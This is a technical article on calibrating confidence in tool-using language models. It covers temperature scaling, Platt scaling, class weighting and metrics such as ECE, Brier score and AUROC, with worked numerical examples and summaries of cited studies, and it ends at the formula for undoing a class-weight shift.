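# Temperature scaling and example reweighting as corrections for miscalibrated confidence in tool-using language models

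## Confidence and calibration in tool-use decisions

Temperature scaling and example reweighting are methods for correcting the probabilities that a machine-learning model produces. Example reweighting makes errors on some training examples, such as the successful ones, count more than errors on others. After training, temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. Both methods are older than large language models. They matter for language models that use tools because these models act on their outputs, so a wrong probability can lead to a wrong payment or a deleted file.

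### How a tool-using agent works

A language model reads text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A tool-using agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web search, a calendar and a program interpreter, with a description of each tool's arguments. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text containing the tool's name and arguments. If it writes a call, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An execution trace is one complete sequence of such calls, or one program that the model writes to do the same job.

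Four decisions in this loop depend on a probability of success. One is whether to call a tool, which depends on how likely the model is to answer correctly without it. Agents tend to call tools too often. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 750 easy tasks that most models can solve without tools. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls, and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

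Another decision is whether to execute a call that the model has already written. A bank transfer to the wrong account is a much more serious error than a weather lookup for the wrong city, which wastes a second. Developers can also choose between several wordings of the same task by estimating each one's chance of success before running any of them.

The last decision is which trace to trust when the model has produced several. Each trace needs its own confidence estimate, because multiplying the confidences of its steps can give the wrong probability for the whole trace even when the confidence for each step is correct. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with a coin in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose that both steps of a two-step trace succeed exactly when the same coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so the product is 25%, but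 the trace succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the product is still 25%, but the trace never succeeds.

### From a raw score to a probability

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its own answer or action being right. In most models it starts as a logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. When there are two outcomes, success and failure, the sigmoid function turns the logit z into a probability:

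p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Inverting the sigmoid function gives the logit, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of ln 9, about 2.20. A confidence of 50% has a logit of 0, and 10% has a logit of −2.20. For more than two options, the softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Three candidate tools with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

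These formulas don't guarantee accurate probabilities. A sigmoid returns a number between 0 and 1 for any score, including one from a badly trained model. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and frequency. According to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, about 80% of the cases given a value close to 0.8 should turn out positive. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures, regardless of the scale of the numbers.

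### Measuring both on ten tool calls

The ten calls below are invented. The last column is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0.

| Tool call | Confidence | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the weather in Oslo | 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
| Convert 250 dollars into euros | 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
| Search the news for a company | 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
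| Read a column of a spreadsheet | 0.9 | success | 0.01 |
| Add a meeting to a calendar | 0.9 | failure | 0.81 |
| Rename a folder of photographs | 0.1 | success | 0.81 |
| Book a table for six | 0.1 | failure | 0.01 |
| Join two tables in a database | 0.1 | failure | 0.01 |
| Redirect a parcel | 0.1 | failure | 0.01 |
| Run a test suite | 0.1 | failure | 0.01 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) computes it by grouping predictions into bins of similar confidence and taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Here, four in five calls succeed in the 90% bin and one in five in the 10% bin, so each bin has a difference of 0.1. Each bin holds half of the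 calls, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10.

The Brier score is the average of the last column. Eight calls contribute 0.01 each and two contribute 0.81 each, for a total of 1.70. Dividing by the ten calls gives a score of 0.17. Lower is better for both measures.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 16 of them, lower confidence in 1, and equal confidence in 8, so AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

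If every confidence were replaced with 50%, ECE would fall to exactly 0, because five of the ten calls succeed. But the new confidences would be useless for choosing between calls. Someone with time for only five calls could use the original confidences to pick the five at 90% and get four successes. With 50% on every call, they would have to pick at random and would get 2.5 successes on average. AUROC reflects this loss, falling from 0.80 to 0.5.

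The Brier score also ranks the two predictors correctly. But it cannot be used alone to measure calibration because, according to scikit-learn's documentation, it mixes calibration with discrimination. A standard decomposition splits it into a calibration error, minus a term for how well the predictor separates easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the base rate. This gives 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17 for the table's predictor and 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for the constant one, so the table's predictor has the better score even though it is worse calibrated.

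Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the binning. If all ten calls are put in a single bin, average confidence and the success rate are both 50%, so the ECE drops from 0.10 to 0 although no probability has changed. Lin and colleagues report that the number of bins, and the choice between equal-width and equal-size bins, can change which of several methods ranks first.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 software tasks, and a second agent built on the same model inspected each proposed fix and estimated the probability that it was right. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but the true success rate was 35%. Platt scaling, which multiplies each logit by one fitted number and adds another, reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. However, the AUROC of the reviews was only 0.58, with a 95% confidence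 interval of 0.46 to 0.70 that includes chance, and Platt scaling could not raise it because it left the ranking unchanged. The corrected reviewer was therefore quite close to the constant predictor, and its probabilities would have been little help to a developer deciding which fixes to accept.

### The threshold rule

A confidence does nothing until something turns it into an action. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that this typically takes an external rule, and for a single tool call the rule is short. Suppose that a correct call gains 1, a wrong one loses 4, and doing nothing gives 0. If the call succeeds with probability p, the expected value of executing it is

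p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is above zero only when p is above 0.8, so the agent should execute the call only if its confidence is higher than 80%. In general, with a gain G and a loss L, the threshold is L / (G + L). With a gain of 1, the threshold is 50% for a loss of 1 and 99% for a loss of 99. The threshold also depends on the alternative to executing. If holding back means interrupting a person, and that counts as a loss of 0.5, the threshold in the first example falls to 70%.

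Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach the same rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but they start from a confidence threshold t and work out the penalty that makes it the right threshold for answering. They want tests to stop rewarding guesses. If a correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, the penalty for a mistake must be t / (1 − t) points, which is 4 points when t = 0.8.

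The rule depends on accurate probabilities. An overconfident agent might assign 90% to calls that succeed 70% of the time. It would execute each call because the expected value seems to be 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, when it is actually 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Over 100 calls, the agent would expect to gain 50 but lose 50 on average, whereas making no calls would have left it at 0. If it had assigned 70%, the rule would have told it not to execute them.

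The same error is harmless if the penalty for a wrong call is only 1. The threshold is then 50%, so 90% and 70% lead to the same action. Miscalibration does harm when it moves a probability across the threshold, and ECE does not account for where the threshold is.

If a model's confidence scores rank calls well, a developer with one tool and fixed stakes can skip calibration and use the cut-off that works best on past data. An agent with fifty tools, each with different stakes, would need a separate cut-off for each tool and enough past calls to find it, whereas calibrated probabilities let one formula cover them all. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), which concerns confidence in tool calls, describes calibration as necessary but not sufficient for its purpose. "Not sufficient" is plainly right, since a constant predictor can be calibrated without distinguishing good calls from bad ones.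 "Necessary" seems a little strong, and holds mainly where the stakes vary.

### Where a confidence comes from

Token probabilities are the most readily available source of confidence estimates. At every position the model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a tool call gives the probability of the model writing exactly that text. This source supplies logits, but they are for which token comes next rather than for whether the call will work. Two spellings of the same correct call split the probability between them, and longer calls tend to get lower products because of their length alone. *Harnessing the Latent Space* therefore uses the product only as one input to a small classifier that predicts whether the call is correct.

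Some services return probabilities but hide the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that temperature scaling gives exactly the same result when the logarithms of the probabilities replace the logits.

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence, which requires access only to the model's text output. Temperature scaling works on logits, so the developer must first convert the stated confidence into one. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) converts a stated confidence c into ln(c / (1 − c)) before applying a temperature. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024) warns against "re-softmaxing", which means feeding stated probabilities into the softmax function as if they were logits. At a temperature of 1, which should leave probabilities unchanged,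 re-softmaxing would turn a stated 90% and 10% into 69% and 31%.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a stated confidence of 100%, because its logit is infinite and dividing infinity by any temperature leaves infinity. This case is not rare. The Gemini 3 Pro agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested put their chance of success at 99% on average before they attempted the tasks. A common workaround is to add a tiny constant before taking the logarithm, but the corrected value then depends partly on the constant.

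The remaining source is a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations. Sun and colleagues first ran each model without tools and recorded which tasks it failed. They then trained a logistic regression to predict those failures from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Because the probe is a logistic regression, it produces a logit directly, and that logit is for whether the model will fail without tools, which is what the decision to call a tool depends on.

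Probes require labelled examples and access to the model's internals. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studies probes as detectors of faulty tool calls in 18 models, needed a second pass over every prompt and response because the fast software that generated the calls exposed only the last layer's activations. A developer who rents a closed model usually cannot access any of its activations.

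### Two meanings of temperature

"Temperature" has two uses in this field. Both divide the logits by a positive number T and then apply the sigmoid or softmax function. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish them by how T is set and what it is for.

A calibration temperature comes from labelled data and corrects a probability. In the table of ten calls, T = 1.585 turns every 90% into 80% and every 10% into 20%, which are the actual success rates. The ranking and text of the calls stay the same, but the agent's decisions may change. If a successful call gains 1 and a failed call loses 4, a call is worth making only when its probability of success exceeds 80%. The five calls at 90% passed this threshold, but at 80% they no longer exceed it, so the agent does not make them. It loses nothing overall by skipping them, because their four gains of 1 and one loss of 4 would cancel out.

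Sampling temperature is a setting that a user or developer chooses by hand to control the randomness of the output. The software divides the token logits by this value before it draws the next token. A high value flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens appear more often, and a value near 0 makes the software take the most likely token almost every time. The setting therefore affects which tool call the model writes. Lowering it makes an agent more repeatable, but the agent can still repeat the same mistake with the same stated confidence of 90%. Sampling temperature can be used alongside a calibration temperature. For example, an agent can write its calls at a sampling temperature of 0 while a probe's logits are divided by a calibration temperature of 1.585.

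## Temperature scaling: from image classifiers to language models

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in 2017. Physicists had already used the same operation in statistical mechanics, and machine-learning researchers had used it when training a small network to imitate a large one. A change in neural networks prompted the study. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems, but by 2017 this was no longer true.

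The change is easy to see on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, misclassified 45% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.9%. A ResNet, in this case a modern network with 110 layers, misclassified 28% but had an ECE of 16.5%, almost all of it from overconfidence.

The training loss is part of the explanation. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. Late in the training of one ResNet, the test error fell from 29% to 27% but the NLL on test images got worse, because the network's confidence matched its accuracy less closely. Guo and colleagues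 also linked miscalibration to greater depth and width and to weaker regularisation (penalties that keep a network's weights small), though they did not claim to have shown that these caused it.

### Fitting one number

With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, temperature scaling gives class k the corrected probability

p_k = e^(z_k / T) / (e^(z₁ / T) + … + e^(z_K / T))

A T above 1 flattens the probabilities towards 1/K each, and a T below 1 sharpens them. To find T, a developer keeps the trained network fixed, runs it on labelled examples not used in training, and picks the T with the lowest NLL on them. NLL is a suitable target because, on average over enough data, only the true probabilities minimise it. The search takes a fraction of a second because it is over a single number and the only local minimum is the global one.

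Suppose that a developer holds out 100 tool calls, all with a logit of 2.2, which is a confidence of 90%. Only 70 of them succeed. If the corrected confidence is p, the average NLL is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

If 70% of the model's answers are correct, the average log loss from reporting confidence p is 0.76 at p = 0.9, 0.63 at p = 0.6, and lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61. The developer therefore needs the T that turns 2.2, the logit of 90%, into the logit of 70%, which is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. Temperature scaling divides the logit by T, so T = 2.2 / 0.85, or about 2.6.

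A new call with a logit of 1 has a confidence of 73%. Dividing the logit by 2.6 gives 0.38, which the sigmoid function converts to a confidence of about 60%. No held-out call had a logit near 1, so this 60% is an extrapolation. It is right only if all the model's logits are inflated by the same factor. If calls at 73% confidence do succeed 73% of the time, lowering their confidence to 60% makes it less accurate.

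### Why one parameter was enough

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with several richer methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset, 15 with images and 4 with documents. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and added constant. Matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on the logits of all the classes. Histogram binning sorts predictions into bins and replaces each confidence with its bin's success rate on held-out data. The table gives selected results as ECE in percent.

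| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 13.24 | 6.48 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet photographs | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge | 4.36 |
| ResNet-50, car models | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 |
| Averaging network, 20 News articles | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 |
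| Averaging network, Reuters articles | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

Matrix scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case, so it should never do worse on the data used to fit it. It failed on new data because it overfitted. For the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, it has 10,100 parameters, but there were only 5,000 held-out images to fit them.

Vector scaling, which had 200 parameters on CIFAR-100, performed very close to temperature scaling. Overfitting doesn't explain this result. Although vector scaling could correct each class differently, Guo and colleagues found that its fitted multipliers were nearly the same for every class. These networks were overconfident by roughly one common factor, which a single temperature could correct.

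Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of Guo and colleagues' 15 image cases, and in the other five it was at most 0.6 percentage points behind the best method, so their claim that it beat all the other methods on images is slightly overstated. It never had the lowest ECE on documents, and on Reuters, where the network was already well calibrated, it made ECE a little worse. But it left every error rate unchanged, whereas histogram binning often changed the predicted class and raised the ResNet's error rate on ImageNet from 22% to 48%.

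### What a temperature cannot change

Temperature scaling doesn't change the error rate because the class with the highest probability stays the same. T is positive, so if z_a is greater than z_b, then z_a / T is greater than z_b / T. The exponential function preserves that order, and so does dividing both results by the same sum.

For a binary score, temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of different calls, so AUROC doesn't change. Each call has one logit z, and its corrected confidence is the sigmoid of z / T, which rises whenever z rises.

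With three or more options, temperature scaling can change the ranking of calls by their top probability. Suppose an agent chooses among three tools for each of two tasks. On the first task the logits are 2, 0 and 0, and the top tool gets 79%. On the second they are 1.2, 0 and −12, and the top tool gets 77%. At T = 3 these probabilities become 49% and 59%. The first falls further because both of the other tools gain substantial probability in that task, while only one does in the second. The preferred tool in each task stays the same, but the agent is now more confident about the second task than the first.

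For a binary score, temperature scaling also cannot move a confidence from one side of 50% to the other. It divides the logit by T, and 50% has a logit of 0, so 50% never moves. A temperature above 1 pulls confidences towards 50%. For example, 2.6 turns 99% into 85%, 90% into 70% and 10% into 30%. A temperature below 1 pushes them away from 50%, so 0.5 turns 90% into 99% and 10% into 1%. Confidences above and below 50% therefore move in opposite directions, and no temperature can lower them all together.

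That matters when a model is too optimistic only on one side of 50%. For example, suppose a model makes 200 calls, half with 90% confidence and half with 10%, and 70% of the first group and 10% of the second succeed. The low confidences are right and the high ones are 20 points too high, so ECE is 0.10. NLL is lowest at T = 1.585, which changes the confidences to 80% and 20%. Both groups are then wrong by 10 points, so ECE is still 0.10. Platt scaling can fix this case exactly by multiplying each logit by 0.69 and subtracting 0.68, because the subtraction shifts every logit in the same direction.

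### Overconfidence from preference training

Language models, unlike image classifiers, acquire much of their overconfidence when developers train them on human preferences. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, it is usually fairly well calibrated. In preference training, people compare two responses, and the model is trained to make the preferred kind more likely. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that calibration deteriorates at this stage across different models and training methods. The preference-trained models in the study had ECEs of 14% to 20%.

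Their explanation is "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a model that matched human opinion would give A 70% of the probability shared between the two. Preference training typically pushes A's share above 70%. The same effect then appears on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

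*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) traces the problem to the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln(r(y_w) / r(y_l)))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, β is a positive constant, and r(y) is how much more likely the model is to write y than it was before this training. The loss is 0.11 when the quantity inside σ is 2.2 and 0.01 when it is 4.6, and it never reaches zero. If the training data contains only one verdict on each pair, widening the gap always lowers the loss. The formula does not tie the model's probabilities to how often its answers are correct.

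This account suggests that temperature scaling should help, since a T above 1 reverses the widening of gaps between logits. It also suggests that temperature scaling alone is not enough for a model that has collapsed onto one option, such as always answering "A", because its logits also need a shift.

### Scaling the letters of an answer

To apply temperature scaling to a language model, a developer must first decide which logits to scale. This is simple for multiple-choice questions. The developer prompts the model to answer with a single letter and reads only the logits of the permitted letters at that position. The language model then works like a classifier with two or four classes.

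Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemma 3 12B in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked the model which of two numbers was a city's latitude and calibrated it on 40,000 such questions. The best temperature was 3.3, which gave an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88. They chose T by minimising ECE rather than NLL, which carries some risk because ECE can also be low when the confidences are useless. In the earlier table of ten tool calls, ECE is 0 at T = 1.585, but it also approaches 0 as T grows and every confidence approaches 50%. NLL is lower at T = 1.585, where it is 0.50, than when every confidence is 50%, where it is 0.69.

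Hu (2026) ran a broader test in *Safety-Flag*. Six general-purpose models classified about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks, answering (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. Hu fitted one temperature per model by minimizing NLL on a random half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits.

| Model | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
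|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Every temperature was well above 1, so every model was overconfident, some severely. At T = 9.0, a confidence of 99% becomes 62%.

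Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118 after scaling, more than twice that of any other model. The 50% fixed point probably explains much of this. Llama flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones, so its logits leaned heavily towards (A). At those rates, its flags were right about 52% of the time, and its decisions not to flag were right about 66% of the time. A temperature flattens both kinds of answer by the same factor, but correcting this model required shifting its logits towards (B). Hu also tested a version of Llama with further training on reasoning, which flagged only 17% of harmless items. Hu notes that temperature scaling alone could not have produced that change.

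Temperature scaling also left the ranking of items by confidence unchanged, as it must when there are only two options. The ranking is useful if people can review the half of the items on which a model is least confident and be left with a lower error rate on the other half. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17% on all items to 8% on the unreviewed half, both before and after scaling. For OLMo-2-7B, it fell only from 32% to 25%, again with or without scaling, although OLMo's ECE before scaling was among the lowest of the six models.

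Hu also asked the models to state their confidence from 1 to 10. These stated confidences were better calibrated than the unscaled letter probabilities for all six models, but they were worse at ranking errors. After scaling, the letter probabilities had the lower ECE for every model except OLMo. A developer who can read the logits therefore gets better calibration by scaling them than by asking for a stated confidence, at least for models like these. Not every developer has that access, and Hu could not run the same analysis on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini because the service hides its token probabilities.

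### A temperature for each token

Most outputs of a language model are longer than one letter. A developer can fit a single T to all the tokens in a set of good responses, but the fitted value may mostly reflect tokens that don't answer the question. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word answers the question, and the others are easy to predict. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that a single temperature fitted this way leaves preference-trained models overconfident, because few of the tokens carry facts.

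Adaptive temperature scaling predicts a separate temperature for each token. It adds one small network layer that takes the language model's last internal activations and outputs a positive number, which scales all the logits at that position. The language model itself does not change.

The layer also has its own training loss. When the model's top token is correct, the loss rewards a high probability for that token, as usual. When the top token is wrong, the loss rewards spreading the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary NLL would instead reward a higher probability for the correct token, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this can raise confidence when the model is wrong.

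They trained the layer on general instructions and tested it on unrelated questions. The table gives the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on two sets of questions with free-text answers.

| Test | Uncorrected | One temperature | One per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

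Part of the improvement comes from the special loss rather than the extra temperatures. When Xie and colleagues trained the same layer with more conventional losses, its ECE on MMLU was 0.149 or higher. The advantage also varied by model. For the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, using one temperature per token gave an ECE of 0.061, only slightly lower than the 0.065 from a single temperature, and a worse Brier score.

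Adaptive scaling preserves the order of the possible next tokens at each position, but it can change how different answers rank by confidence. For example, an answer at 90% that gets a temperature of 4 drops to 63%, below an answer at 80% that gets a temperature of 1. Adaptive scaling can therefore improve or damage discrimination, while a single T for a binary score leaves it unchanged.

### Scaling the meanings of sampled answers

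Semantic confidence is confidence in an answer's meaning, so it counts "Paris" and "the French capital" as the same answer. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and used a second model to group those with the same meaning. The simplest of their seven measures is a group's share of the answers, so a group of eight has a confidence of 80%. The final answer comes from the group with the highest confidence.

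Lamb and colleagues fitted a calibration temperature on labelled data and then used it as the sampling temperature for the ten answers. The method therefore generates new answers, groups and confidences rather than rescaling an existing semantic confidence.

A hypothetical example shows how this can improve the ranking. A model answers one question correctly and another incorrectly. At a low temperature, all ten samples agree on each question, so both answers get 100% confidence. At a higher temperature, the samples for the first question still agree because the alternatives were very unlikely, but the samples for the second split into several groups, the largest containing five. The correct answer stays at 100%, while the wrong one falls to 50%. Dividing a binary logit by T would not break this tie, because equal logits stay equal.

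The results follow this pattern. On SQuAD, a test in which the answer appears in a supplied passage, Qwen-2.5-7B was right about 94% of the time. Its simplest semantic confidence was well calibrated before any fitting, with a calibration error of 0.051, but its AUROC was 0.534, hardly better than chance. With the fitted temperature, the AUROC rose to 0.726, while the calibration error rose slightly to 0.058. (Lamb and colleagues measured calibration much as ECE does, but with equal numbers of answers in each bin.)

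The fitted temperature can also change the final answer, so some of this gain could come from a different set of errors rather than from better confidence. Lamb and colleagues ruled this out in a version where they took the final answer from the model's most likely tokens, which the temperature could not change, and measured uncertainty by the spread of the sampled meanings. On SQuAD, Qwen's AUROC still rose from 0.590 to 0.707.

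Changing the temperature does not always improve both calibration and AUROC. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from memory, the calibration error of one of the seven measures fell to 0.036, from 0.135 at the fixed temperature of 0.5 used in earlier work, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.739 to 0.709.

Lamb and colleagues also compared their single temperature with adaptive scaling, and the single temperature usually did better. For Qwen on TriviaQA, calibration error was 0.080 with the single temperature and 0.204 with adaptive scaling. They think this is because setting a temperature for each token lets adaptive scaling reduce its loss on filler words that carry no meaning. Xie and colleagues had argued the opposite, that a single temperature fits the filler words but not the answer.

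Both can be right, because the experiments differed. Xie and colleagues fitted their temperatures on long, general responses and scored the token probabilities of individual answers. Lamb and colleagues fitted theirs on short answers from the same datasets they tested on, and scored agreement between samples. Short answers contain much less filler to distort a single temperature. On this reading, a single temperature is a reasonable first choice for short outputs of one kind, such as the name of a tool. The case for a separate temperature for each token is stronger when an agent writes a long explanation around a few tokens that matter.

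## Class weights: a pneumonia detector and the shift in its probabilities

A temperature moves confidences away from 50% or towards it, but it cannot raise or lower all of them together. Class weighting can, because it counts errors on one class, such as successful traces, more than errors on the other during training. Focal loss instead weights each example by its difficulty. In theory, a class weight adds the same constant to every logit, so a developer can predict its effect before training.

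### Why developers weight rare successes

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 hard tasks and succeeds at 100. A classifier that always predicts failure is right 90% of the time. A classifier with perfect probabilities can make the same predictions. If every task has between a 1% and a 40% chance of success, a classifier with a 50% cut-off predicts failure for all of them, including the 100 that succeed.

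Developers often respond by weighting each success by the ratio of failures to successes, here 9, so that both classes have the same total weight. In Probabl's scikit-learn tutorial *Miscalibration caused by data points reweighting*, the test set had 45,000 cases, 670 of them from the rare class. An unweighted logistic regression detected 44% of the rare cases, and one with balanced weights detected 71%. But the balanced model also raised more than 6,000 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 96% to 7%.

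The weighted model's probabilities were badly miscalibrated. Its ROC curve was the same as before, so the weights had not improved the ranking. Probabl recommends training without the weights and lowering the cut-off instead, which also finds more of the rare cases but doesn't change the probabilities.

### The size of the shift

Take a group of similar tasks that succeed with probability p, and let q be the confidence that the classifier assigns to them. With a weight of w on successes, the loss is −w ln q for a task that succeeds and −ln(1 − q) for one that fails. The average loss over the group is

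−w p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to q is zero:

−w p / q + (1 − p) / (1 − q) = 0

This rearranges to w p (1 − q) = (1 − p) q, and solving for q gives

q = w p / (w p + 1 − p)

With w = 1, q equals p, so the ordinary log loss is lowest at the true probability. With any other weight, the odds q / (1 − q) are w times the true odds. Taking logarithms gives

logit q = logit p + ln w

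Weighting the successes by w shifts the log-odds by the constant ln w. Copying them has the same effect. If each success appears nine times in the training data, a group with 10 successes and 90 failures becomes one with 90 of each, and the best confidence for it is 50%.

The table shows the shift for w = 9, where ln w is 2.20.

| True chance of success | True logit | Logit after weighting | Reported confidence |
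|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −2.40 | 8% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | −0.85 | 1.35 | 79% |
| 50% | 0 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 | 99% |

An agent that acted on these confidences would make serious mistakes. The earlier threshold for executing a call was 80%, based on a gain of 1 if the call is correct and a loss of 4 if it is wrong. With w = 9, a call with 80% confidence has only a 31% chance of being correct, and executing it loses about 2.5 on average.

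### Why a temperature cannot undo it

Temperature scaling leaves a confidence of 50% unchanged and cannot move any other confidence across 50%. The tasks with a true chance of 10% therefore stay at 50%. A high T can lower the confidence on tasks with a true chance of 30% from 79% towards 50%, but never below it.

Suppose a developer fits a temperature anyway, on held-out tasks split evenly between these two kinds. Raising T always lowers the NLL, so T grows without limit. In the limit, both kinds get 50% confidence. ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.30, but the confidences no longer separate the tasks the model does better on from those it does worse on.

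Subtracting ln w from the logits corrects both kinds exactly. The logits 0 and 1.35 become −2.20 and −0.85, which correspond to confidences of 10% and 30%. The correction needs no held-out data, but it assumes that the developer knows w and that training produced a shift of ln w.

Platt scaling makes neither assumption, because it fits both a multiplier a and an added constant b to held-out data. Temperature scaling is the special case where b is 0 and a is 1 / T. In this example, Platt scaling would give a = 1 and b = −2.20.

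Platt scaling can also correct a model that is both shifted and overconfident. Suppose training doubles every logit after adding the shift, so the 30% tasks have a logit of 2.70. Subtracting 2.20 alone leaves 0.50, a confidence of 62%. Platt scaling with a = 0.5 and b = −2.20 gives −0.85, which is 30% again. The held-out tasks must keep their natural success rate and be weighted equally, because a developer who balances them too will fit the shift instead of removing it.

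Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling because it can follow any rising curve, but it has more to estimate and so needs more data. It sorts the held-out cases by score and fits a step function that never falls, merging neighbouring groups whose success rates are in the wrong order. Suppose that four equal groups, from the lowest scores to the highest, succeed 5%, 12%, 8% and 40% of the time. Isotonic regression gives the middle two groups 10% each and leaves the others alone. Merging also creates ties, which can reduce discrimination.

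### The pneumonia detector

The formula for q describes a model that minimises its loss perfectly, which a trained network might not do. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested the formula on a pneumonia detector. They retrained the 121-layer network from *CheXNet* (2017), which takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability of pneumonia. Only about 1.3% of the 112,120 X-rays in the dataset are labelled as pneumonia, so the original developers had weighted pneumonia cases by roughly 99 to 1.

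Caplin and colleagues tried weights of 1, 9 and 99, which they express as shares of the total weight (0.5, 0.9 and 0.99). At a weight of 99, the formula turns a 1.3% chance of pneumonia into a confidence of about 56%.

The researchers divided the X-rays into ten parts, using seven for training, two for validation and one for testing, and rotated the parts through these roles. They trained 400 networks for each weight. Each X-ray's final confidence was the average output of 80 networks that had not trained on it. They sorted the X-rays into ten equal groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its pneumonia rate.

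Without weighting, confidence closely matched the pneumonia rate in all ten groups. With a weight of 9 the confidences were much too high, and with 99 they were higher still. But in both cases they lay very close to the curve the formula predicts. Caplin and colleagues call such confidences "loss-calibrated", meaning that replacing every instance of one confidence with another value would not reduce the weighted loss. The network was miscalibrated because it successfully minimised a loss that rewards inflated confidence.

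Their recovery method is to invert the formula:

p = q / (q + w (1 − q))

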